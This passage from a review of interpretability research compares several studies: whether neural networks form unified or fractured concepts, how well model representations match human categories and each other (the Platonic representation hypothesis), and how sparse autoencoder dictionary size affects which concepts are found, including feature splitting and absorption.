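They then looked for a way to get good wiring without copying a bred network. Their method compares the patterns of neurons in the same layer, disconnects one neuron from each pair with nearly identical patterns, and trains the remaining network further. In one case this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its patterns clearer and more symmetrical. Three standard methods for removing weights did not do this, even when they left about as many weights, so which connections remain seems to matter more than how many there are.

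The number of layers also mattered. With the method, the skull network developed tidy patterns with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13. The best depth differed between pictures and tended to be greater for more complex ones. The method also worked on pictures from outside Picbreeder, including a car and a cat, but it worked less well on a butterfly against a natural background.

These results show that gradient descent can find fairly clean concepts, but only under conditions that developers would struggle to arrange. A language model stores a huge number of concepts in one network, and no single depth is likely to be ideal for all of them. When Do and colleagues trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, the tidy structure disappeared even with pruning.

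The visible patterns are better evidence than the scores in the paper. To score a network, Do and colleagues changed each weight a little and had a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. A weight with no visible effect would pass, so the score measures robustness more than whether each weight controls a separate aspect of the picture. The paper is also inconsistent about what the judge's "yes" means. In the main text, it means that the object is still recognisable, but under the prompt in the appendix, it means that the content has changed.

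The paper's theory has a similar weakness. It counts the possible solutions and concludes that messy ones outnumber tidy ones as a network gets wider or deeper. For a task with three parts, the paper's own table puts the tidy share at the ideal size at about 0.26%. This contradicts the theory's claim that nearly all solutions at that size are tidy, so that training has to find one.

The experiments with single pictures also have a more basic limitation. A network that draws only one skull gains nothing from a separate concept of a mouth, because the mouth never varies. Dogs do vary, so a network that has to predict photographs of many kinds of dog could gain from representing coat length separately from size. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might eventually produce a unified representation, but leave this for future work. The failure with the skull, butterfly and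 apple does not settle the question, because a network trained on three unrelated pictures gains little from separating the parts of any one of them.

### Training a network to be tidy

If ordinary training produces messy concepts because nothing in the loss discourages them, developers could add something to training that does. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) do this in *Are UFOs Real?* with a second network they call a unified factored organizer, or UFO. Two of the four authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the skull experiment.

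The organizer is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. A regular pattern is easy to rebuild this way and an irregular one is hard, so the error in rebuilding gives a rough measure of irregularity. The main network's loss becomes

L = L_task + λ · L_organizer

where L_task is the usual error on the task, L_organizer is the average squared error in rebuilding the main network's activity, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The sparse autoencoders that researchers use to find concepts usually describe a network after training. The organizer changes what the network learns.

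In one of the butterfly experiments, the organizer takes a neuron's activity at all 65,536 pixels and squeezes it into just two numbers. Training then goes as follows:

- The researchers rescale each neuron's activity to the same average and spread. Otherwise the main network could reduce the error simply by making all its activity very weak.
- They keep λ at zero for the first 1,000 steps, so that the main network can begin to learn the picture, and then raise it gradually.
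- At each step, they first update the main network with the organizer held fixed, and then update the organizer.
- The organizer learns only from the quarter of each neuron's pattern that it already rebuilds best. If it learned from everything, it would adapt to the irregular parts, and the main network would have less reason to remove them.

Another version compresses a whole layer's response to one input instead of one neuron's response to all inputs. This is more practical for large networks because the organizer does not have to grow with the number of possible inputs.

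With either version, the butterfly networks had more regular hidden patterns than a conventionally trained network, and their neurons were more likely to be symmetrical. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks reproduced the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The single-neuron version also produced many near-copies of the same regular patterns, whereas a unified representation should store each concept only once. Regular patterns also do not guarantee that features such as wing size and colour can be controlled separately.

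Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether tidier patterns help a network learn. They used grokking, in which a network first learns its training examples and then, much later and quite suddenly, starts to solve new ones. The task was division modulo 97, where numbers start again from 0 after 96. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Some also had weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights a little at each step and is known to speed up grokking. The table shows the median number of steps before a network solved 99% of the problems it had not seen.

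| Training method | Median steps | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and organizer | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Organizer alone | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |

In the best of four versions, the organizer made grokking about 12 times faster with weight decay and 114 times faster without it. With weight decay, the other three versions were between 2 and 7.5 times faster than the baseline. The speedups are measured in training steps, and each step takes more computation because there is a second network to train. Part of the benefit seems to come from compression alone, since in one version an organizer that kept its random starting weights still made grokking about three times faster.

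The results are strong evidence that, at least on this task, a network can generalise much sooner if its loss rewards regular activity. They also weaken the idea that clean concepts require people to breed networks without a goal. But solving new division problems does not test whether one concept can change without affecting another. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a large language model.

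### From small networks to language models

The best-known example of possible fracture in a language model comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but when Kumar and colleagues asked it about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time instead of 9. They concluded that the model used different methods for adding different things. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Its training may have merged the methods into one, or it may have learned enough separate methods to cover all the common cases. Correct answers can't show which happened, as in the skull experiment, where both skulls are correct at every pixel.

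Results from newer models are ambiguous in the same way. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed to replace the words at those positions in a sentence. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the model did not apply one general method to both tasks. The tasks are not quite equivalent, though, because changing a word can make the rest of the sentence ungrammatical. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes that preserved the prompt's meaning.

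Linear probes can read the board from a network trained on Othello, but researchers found that such a network works out the board using a large collection of local rules. For example, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. A person would use one rule for the whole board. A probe can therefore read a concept easily from a single direction even when the network computes that concept in many disconnected pieces.

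Other findings count against widespread fracture. Sheppard and colleagues note that language models represent colours and counting in orderly curved shapes, much like the circle of weekdays, and take this as a sign of good representation. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains why a transformer might represent independent things separately. If a situation has three independent parts with 10 possible states each, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. A network that stores the probabilities for each part in a separate subspace needs only 3 × 9 = 27 dimensions, because each part's probabilities add up to 1, so the tenth follows from the other nine. This loses no information as long as the parts are independent. For example, a dog's breed is independent of the day of the week but not of its coat.

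Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data may explain the mixed evidence, because models could form more unified representations of common topics and more fractured ones of rare topics. If they are right, a model's concept of a dog should be less fractured than its concept of a golden retriever, which should in turn be less fractured than its concept of a breed that few people write about.

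## The view that networks share broad human categories but not fine distinctions

The third view is that networks share much the same broad categories with people and with each other, but differ in the finer distinctions. Fractured concepts could produce this pattern if they are most common in rare topics. But a network could also store every concept unfractured and still draw the boundaries between fine categories in different places.

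Most of the evidence concerns similarity. Researchers look at which items a network represents as alike, rather than searching it for a particular concept such as dog. They then compare this pattern with human judgements or with the pattern in another network.

### Categories and their typical members

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people how well items such as "chair" fit categories such as "furniture". Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, combined three of these datasets, with 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with more than 40 language models. They grouped each model's item vectors using k-means, a standard method for finding groups whose members are close to the group's average. They gave it the correct number of groups but no category labels.

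They scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a chance-level match. The average was about 0.45 for the vectors entering a model's first layer and about 0.55 in the best-matching layers, so the models share much of the human scheme, but far from all of it. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million weights, scored as high as or higher than models a hundred times larger did, at 0.60, and simple word vectors did about as well as recent models. This fits Nava and Wyart's account, in which broad categories come from word statistics.

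The models did much worse on typicality, or how good an example of its category each item is. The researchers ranked items by the cosine between each item's vector and its category's vector, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared this ranking with people's. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best matched people's typicality rankings less closely than the input vectors did.

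However, cosine similarity to the category's name is a crude way to measure typicality, because it also reflects what the vector for "bird" encodes about grammar and the contexts in which the word occurs. A trained probe might recover typicality from the same vectors. Typicality also differs somewhat from how finely a model distinguishes concepts. A model could distinguish every breed of dog and still rank their typicality differently than people do.

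### The compression comparison

Shani and colleagues explain the results by compression. In their view, language models group things more economically than people do and lose some meaning in the process. They measure this with

L = I(X; C) + β · D

where X stands for the items and C for the groups. The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. For n items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, it is

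I(X; C) = log₂ n − (1/n) · Σ nⱼ log₂ nⱼ

The second term, D, is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and β sets how much D counts. The researchers used β = 1. Splitting eight animals into two groups of four gives I = 3 − (1/8)(8 + 8) = 1 bit. Putting each animal in its own group would raise I to 3 bits but reduce D to 0, while putting all eight in one group would reduce I to 0 but give the largest D. A low L therefore means a good compromise between having few groups and keeping them tight.

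The models' groups had a lower L than the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical efficiency, whereas people keep looser categories that help them reason flexibly.

The comparison favours the models by design, though. K-means groups a model's vectors to keep the spread within each group small, and D measures that spread. The human categories have no vectors of their own, so one can only measure their spread using the model's vectors, which had no part in forming them. Almost any human scheme would score worse on this comparison, even a very economical one. L also showed no clear relation to how well a model did on a large test of general knowledge.

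The training task may be a better explanation for part of the mismatch. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, point out that ordinary training rewards a model only for the exact word that comes next. If the text has "placed", a model gets no credit for expecting "attached". They gave nine small models further training with a loss that accepts any word in a set T of synonyms:

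L_concept = −log Σ p(t), summed over every t in T

Suppose a model gives "placed" a probability of 0.2 and its synonyms another 0.3. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, but the new loss also counts the synonyms' probability, so it is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. After this training, the models' vectors agreed better with human ratings of how similar two sentences are. Training with sets of random words did not have the same effect. The models became more human-like by learning to ignore the choice between synonyms, so part of their mismatch with people came from drawing some distinctions too finely.

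### Choosing the odd one out

Another way to measure similarity is to show someone three things and ask which is least like the other two. The answer depends on all three, so a dog and a cat go together if the third is a lorry, but perhaps not if it is a wolf. Researchers have collected 4.7 million such choices from people for THINGS, a set of 1,854 everyday objects. Random guessing would match a third of these choices, and because people disagree, even the best possible predictor would match only about two thirds.

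In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected new human judgements about triplets of objects at three levels. Coarse triplets contain objects from broadly different categories, fine triplets contain objects from the same category, and boundary triplets test where one category ends and another begins. The table shows how often vision models picked the same object as most people, and how well people agreed with each other. The last column shows the results for the same models after the researchers trained them on human-like judgements.

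| Triplets | Agreement among people | Ordinary models | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Fine | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Boundary | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

These results support only the part of the view about fine distinctions. Most ordinary models did badly on those, but many did even worse on coarse ones. For example, one image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because their colours, textures or backgrounds were similar. Agreement was best at the boundaries between categories, which is unsurprising for classifiers because they are trained to sort images into labelled classes. That training does not reward putting lizards closer to dogs than to cucumbers. The categories that Shani and colleagues call broad, such as birds and furniture, also test boundaries, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

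Muttenthaler and colleagues first applied a linear transformation to the representations of an existing vision model, fitting it to the THINGS choices. The transformed representations predicted 61.7% of new choices, against a ceiling of 66.7%. A linear transformation can only stretch, shrink, rotate or mix directions that the representation already has, so most of the information behind people's choices was already readable from the model, but ordinary distances gave it the wrong weight. The researchers then used the transformed model to label many new triplets and trained other models on them.

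Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the object properties behind people's odd-one-out choices with those behind the choices of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They used the network's vectors to pick the odd one out in 20 million triplets, then looked for a small set of properties that could explain its choices. Human raters judged most of the properties behind people's choices to be about meaning, such as "food-related", but many more of the network's properties were visual, such as "round" or "green", or mixed the two. Four other image networks showed the same bias.

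Language models differ from people in nearly the opposite way. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million choices each from GPT-3.5, which received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision, which received pictures. People's choices depended on properties such as red, white, tubular and spherical that had no counterpart in the models. But the models' categories were finer in that they had separate properties for vegetables, headwear and livestock, where people used broader ones such as food. People can tell vegetables from nuts, as Du and colleagues note, but the distinction affected their choices less.

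*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in ratings of about 4,400 words. The models' ratings matched people's fairly well on features unrelated to the senses, but poorly on those involving perception and movement. Whether a network shares a fine distinction with people thus seems to depend on whether that distinction mattered in its training data, and a long text about vegetables may never mention that carrots are tapered.

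### Vectors and answers

Shani and colleagues used models' vectors, whereas Du and colleagues mostly used models' answers. This choice can affect how closely a model appears to match people. Du and colleagues tried both methods on two open models and compared the resulting similarities among 48 objects with people's. For Qwen2-VL, a model that takes in images and text, similarities based on its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with the human similarities, compared with 0.42 for those based on its vectors. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49.

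A model's answer draws on many layers of processing, and the question indicates what kind of similarity is relevant, whereas a cosine between two vectors treats every direction alike. This may explain some of the weak typicality results, but the small difference for Llama suggests that it doesn't explain all of them. Neither study compared the two methods on typicality.

A model's answers are not a neutral measure either. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, an older study, obtained similarities from a language model in several ways, and the results depended on which question was asked.

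In this 2023 work, distances based on lists of features the model had confirmed explained 89% of the variation in distances based on people's lists, but distances based on the model's direct ratings of pairs explained only 32%. The similarities measured from people's answers were much more consistent from one kind of question to another.

Newer models had not closed the gap with people by 2025. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used vectors from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights to predict the THINGS choices, but accuracy stayed below the ceiling of about 68%. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models, but did clearly worse than the models with further training. Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 because their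 method needs the models' vectors. None of these tests covers a model released in 2026.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Networks could also agree with one another on distinctions that people do not make. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a common representation of reality as they grow and learn from more data, whether the data are pictures, text or sound. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms. It is related to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but is about measured similarity between networks.

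Their main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each item i, the researchers found the k other items whose pictures were nearest to its own in the vision model, a set we can call Aᵢ, and the k whose captions were nearest in the language model, Bᵢ. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap:

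score = (1/n) · Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Here is an invented example with six items and k = 1.

| Item | Nearest picture | Nearest caption | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | Labrador | Labrador | 1 |
| Labrador | golden retriever | golden retriever | 1 |
| Poodle | golden retriever | Labrador | 0 |
| Hatchback | van | van | 1 |
| Van | hatchback | lorry | 0 |
| Lorry | van | van | 1 |

The score is 4/6, or about 0.67. If the two models had nothing in common, each neighbour in one list would have a k/(n − 1) chance of appearing in the other, so the expected score would be 1/5 = 0.2.

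When k = 2, each dog's two nearest neighbours in both models are the other two dogs, and each vehicle's are the other two vehicles. The score rises to its maximum of 1, against a chance level of 0.4. The models still disagree about poodles and vans, but the score no longer reflects this. With larger neighbourhoods, the measure tests only whether the models separate dogs from vehicles.

Huh and colleagues used k = 10 with 1,024 items, where chance is about 0.01. They found scores well above this, and stronger language models scored higher.

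### A larger collection

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that 1,024 items are too few to test fine distinctions. If the collection contains a golden retriever and only one other dog, that dog will be the retriever's nearest neighbour in both the vision model and the language model, because nothing else is closer. They kept the original 1,024 items but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million others, using the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

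With k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is about one shared neighbour for every 12 items. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall was not inevitable. When Koepke and colleagues increased k with the collection to always cover the nearest 1%, the agreement between pictures and text stayed stable. Stronger language models also tended to match vision better for the nearest 1%, but this trend disappeared for the nearest ten among a million.

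A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so the two models share something fairly specific. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every neighbourhood size, so a tiny overlap is poor evidence of convergence. They give the example of a photograph of a car, for which the two models make different fine distinctions. The vision model's nearest picture shows a car in the same pose, while the language model's nearest caption describes the same model of car in any pose.

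Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which could explain the gap. To test this, the researchers had Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. They ranked the distances between all pairs of items in each model, then correlated the two rankings, a method called representational similarity analysis. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, reaching only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models.

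Koepke and colleagues conclude that the gap is widest for the finest structure, but some of their figures do not fit this well. When they compared only photographs within the same ImageNet class, agreement between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the level between vision models. When they compared class averages, agreement was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, agreement within classes was about as good as agreement between them. ImageNet also gives golden retrievers their own class, so the comparison between classes already includes differences between breeds, and the differences within that class concern things like pose and setting.

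### Correcting for size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

Width and depth can both inflate similarity scores between networks. Width is the number of dimensions in each vector. Some measures compare the whole pattern of similarities at once, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which gives most weight to the directions along which the representations vary most. When there are many dimensions and few items, even unrelated representations get a CKA score well above zero. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 10-layer networks allow 100 comparisons and two 30-layer networks allow 900, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

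Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture has a random one, and to repeat the entire analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. This shows what scores arise by chance. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score is

s_corrected = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

For instance, a raw score of 0.4 with τ = 0.3 becomes 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14.

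They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 items as the original study. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall layout, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. However, a correlation of 0.45 still indicates some relationship, and it describes how agreement changes with ability rather than how much agreement there is.

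### Neighbours and distances

CKA and the nearest-neighbour score differ in two ways. CKA covers the whole layout and depends on the sizes of the similarities, while the nearest-neighbour score covers small regions and depends only on which items are closest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences, using the same 1,024 items and the same number of model pairs.

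For the whole layout, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. To test distances as well, they gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of

w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks and τ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets the tolerance. If a link has a length of 0.5 in one network and 0.4 in the other, its weight is 0.80 for τ = 1 but only 0.11 for τ = 0.1.

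Without the weights, all 204 pairs agreed significantly more than chance on both neighbours and trees, and agreement tended to rise with model size. With τ = 0.1, the scores fell to 39% of their unweighted level for neighbours and 35% for trees. With τ = 0.01, they fell to about 6% for both. Stricter weights must lower the scores to some extent, so it is more informative that the rise with model size also flattened. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which items belong together, both nearby and across the whole layout, but much less on how far apart they are.

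The tree is a weak test of the whole layout. It always includes the link between an item and its nearest neighbour, because otherwise replacing a longer link with that one would shorten the tree. These links make up at least half of any tree, so a high correlation between the tree scores and the neighbour scores is expected. Across the model pairs, it was 0.968. The evidence for agreement on distances is weaker at both scales, but the evidence for agreement on the overall layout adds less to Gröger and colleagues' result than it first appears to.

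### Language models compared with each other

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, used representational similarity analysis to compare 16 language models, from BERT-like ones to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, on sentences from the web. Average agreement between models was about 0.53 when they counted all pairs of sentences. It fell to 0.31 when they counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the nearest 20% of the other's neighbours, and to about 0.10 for the nearest 0.5%.

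The low figure partly reflects the method, so it is weaker evidence than it seems against the Aristotelian result and for the view that networks share only broad structure. Distances among close neighbours vary little, so small differences between models can easily change the neighbours' order. The measure also includes any pair of sentences that are close in either model, and pairs that are close in only one lower the correlation, which can fall below zero. In a simulation by Wu and Khosla, shuffling the items within each category gave a score of −0.16 for the nearest neighbours, so a score of 0.10 reflects more agreement than its closeness to zero suggests.

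Their other tests selected sentences by meaning instead of distance. The models agreed about as well among paraphrases of the same sentence (0.50) as across unrelated sentences (0.48). Among sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words, agreement fell to 0.33.

They also gave one model altered sentences. Changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle" reduced agreement from 0.43 to 0.18. Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" made hardly any difference. Each model may well represent who advised whom, but the similarities the models share depend mostly on which words such sentences contain. Even lists of made-up words gave an agreement of 0.31, so some of the shared structure has little to do with concepts.

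### Why the results conflict

The studies use "local" for very different neighbourhoods, and they require different things to match.

| Study | Networks compared | Smallest neighbourhood | What has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koepke and colleagues | vision and language | 1 in 15 million | which items are neighbours |
| Gröger and colleagues | vision and language | about 1 in 100 | which items are neighbours |
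| You and colleagues | vision and language | about 1 in 100 | neighbours, then also distances |
| Wu and Khosla | language only | 1 in 200 | the order of distances |

The size of the neighbourhood explains most of the conflict between Koepke and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 can all be dogs even if the networks don't agree at all about breeds, so one study treats as local what the other treats as coarse agreement. The correction for chance cannot explain the difference, because chance overlap is negligible in a collection of millions. For measures like CKA, however, the correction removes much of the apparent convergence as models grow.

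The difference between Wu and Khosla's result and the Aristotelian one has more to do with the measure than with neighbourhood size, which is similar in both (1 in 200 and 1 in 100). Two models can agree that ten sentences are close to a given one but rank those ten quite differently, as You and colleagues' results on distances would also suggest. Both results can be true, since the two studies also address different questions. Gröger and colleagues ask whether agreement grows as models improve, while Wu and Khosla ask whether a given pair of models agrees more on the overall layout or on small regions.

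The type of data explains another part of the disagreement over fine distinctions. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, six language models from different families ordered the detailed captions within an ImageNet class in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Networks can therefore agree on fine distinctions, at least when they process the same descriptions of the same kind of thing. Agreement is much weaker between a network trained on photographs of golden retrievers and one trained only on text about them.

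## The view that the grain depends on the measuring tool

In the similarity studies, how much networks agreed on fine distinctions depended on how many neighbours the researchers counted. The fourth view is that results from other tools also depend on their settings, so a researcher may find "dog" or "golden retriever" in a network because of a setting chosen before the search. The argument is mostly about sparse autoencoders, because whoever trains one has to choose its number of latents.

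### How a sparse autoencoder works

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers run a large amount of text through a language model and record the representation x of each piece of text at one layer. The encoder turns x into a list f of activations, one for each latent. The decoder turns this list back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

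Each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The dictionary size is the number of latents, usually many times the number of dimensions in x.

Training minimises the loss

L = |x − x̂|² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations and so favours having only a few latents active at a time. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by combining tiny activations with very long directions. Some newer designs, known as TopK, have no penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input.

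For example, suppose x is (3, 4) and there are two latents, with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and subtracts 1. The first activation is 1.8 + 3.2 − 1 = 4. The second is 2.4 − 2.4 − 1 = −1, which ReLU sets to 0. The decoder returns 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2). The squared error is 1, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 1.4.

Researchers then interpret each latent by reading the texts that activate it most. They may also have a language model describe the latent and test how well the description predicts when the latent is active. But a good score is weak evidence that the network has the concept. Shi and colleagues cite autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

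### The hope for a complete list

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list all of a network's concepts. They could then check the list for safety, for instance to confirm that a model will never lie. According to Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), the units in such a list would have to be unique (there is only one correct list), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They call such units canonical, and argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that sparse autoencoders do not find them.

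Proponents of this view start from feature splitting, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2023. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as ordinary letters and digits. A larger dictionary for the same model had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. A punctuation latent can likewise split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

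Leask and Bussmann compared dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A dictionary of 768 latents had one for days of the week in general, while a dictionary of 49,152 had separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The direction of the general latent was close to the average of the directions for single days. Someone with only the small dictionary might conclude that the model does not tell the days apart, although the model was the same in both cases.

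### How much of a larger dictionary is new

A larger dictionary might only divide old concepts more finely, or it might also contain concepts that the smaller one missed. To find out, Leask and colleagues added latents one at a time from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A latent with new information should reduce the smaller dictionary's error in reconstructing the network's representations, while a latent that repeats information already there should increase the error, because that information is then added twice.

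Leask and colleagues found that small dictionaries are incomplete. Their GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest latents in the 768-latent dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Adding latents from the larger dictionary to the smaller one tended to reduce the reconstruction error if their highest cosine similarity with the smaller dictionary's latents was below about 0.7, and to increase it otherwise. They used 0.7 as the cutoff for calling a latent novel.

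Later work often describes the share of novel latents as small. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) write that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent novel concepts. They credit Leask and colleagues, but the figure probably comes from an earlier blog post, Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), which gives about 35%. Both the post and Leask and colleagues' paper report 657 novel latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary, or 43%.

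These are shares of the whole larger dictionary, so one that kept all 768 old latents and added 768 entirely new ones would be only 50% novel. Compared with that maximum, 43% is high, and even 35% would mean that most of the extra capacity went to new information. The result depends on the cutoff, which the blog post calls somewhat arbitrary. For dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, a cutoff of 0.4 worked better.

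One reader of the post said any dictionary is likely to be too fine in some places and too coarse in others, since it splits some concepts while others are still too rare to get a latent. If so, no single dictionary size gives the right grain for every concept. For example, a dictionary could have separate latents for different types of punctuation but none for golden retrievers.

### Latents made of other latents

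Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with a single latent. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

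To look for such combinations, they trained a meta-dictionary, a sparse autoencoder whose inputs are the directions of another dictionary's latents instead of a model's representations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and was applied to the 49,152 latents of a GPT-2 dictionary, with about four meta-latents active for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

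The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of smaller dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries are not atomic, but weaker evidence that the network has no concept of Einstein. The meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so the rest may contain what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The direction for a fine concept may also be the direction for a coarser one plus something extra, as with "dog" and "animal". The fine concept would then partly break down into coarser ones even when the network uses it as a unit.

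### Absorption

A dictionary can also keep a broad latent that has gaps. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. Its main example is a latent that seems to detect words starting with S but does not activate on "short".

A hypothetical example shows why optimizing for sparsity favors such a gap. Suppose 10% of the words in a text start with S and 1% are "short". A dictionary with a separate latent for each concept activates both latents on "short". If the "short" latent instead points in the sum of the two directions, it absorbs the concept "starts with S", and the broad latent can stay off for that word. This reduces the average number of these latents active per word from 0.11 to 0.10.

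| Latents | "Starts with S" active | "Short" active | Average active per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 10% of words | 1% of words | 0.11 |
| Absorbed | 9% of words | 1% of words | 0.10 |

Both versions reconstruct the representation perfectly, so the sparser one has the lower loss. The loss penalizes the sum of the activations rather than the number of active latents, but the result is similar. If the two directions are at right angles and each concept has a strength of 1, the penalty for "short" is 2 with separate latents and √2, or about 1.41, with a single combined latent.

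Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known features. When the features appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature appeared only with another, as "short" does with "starts with S", the latent for the broader feature stopped activating whenever the narrower feature was present.

In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, one latent responded to most words that start with S. It did not respond to "short", where only a latent for that word did. This narrower latent pointed only slightly in the direction that a linear probe had found for "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the main latent did. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

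Removing the narrower latent greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the same direction for "short" as for other S-words, and the exception existed only in the dictionary. By analogy, a "dog" latent that does not activate on golden retrievers would not show that the model fails to treat them as dogs.

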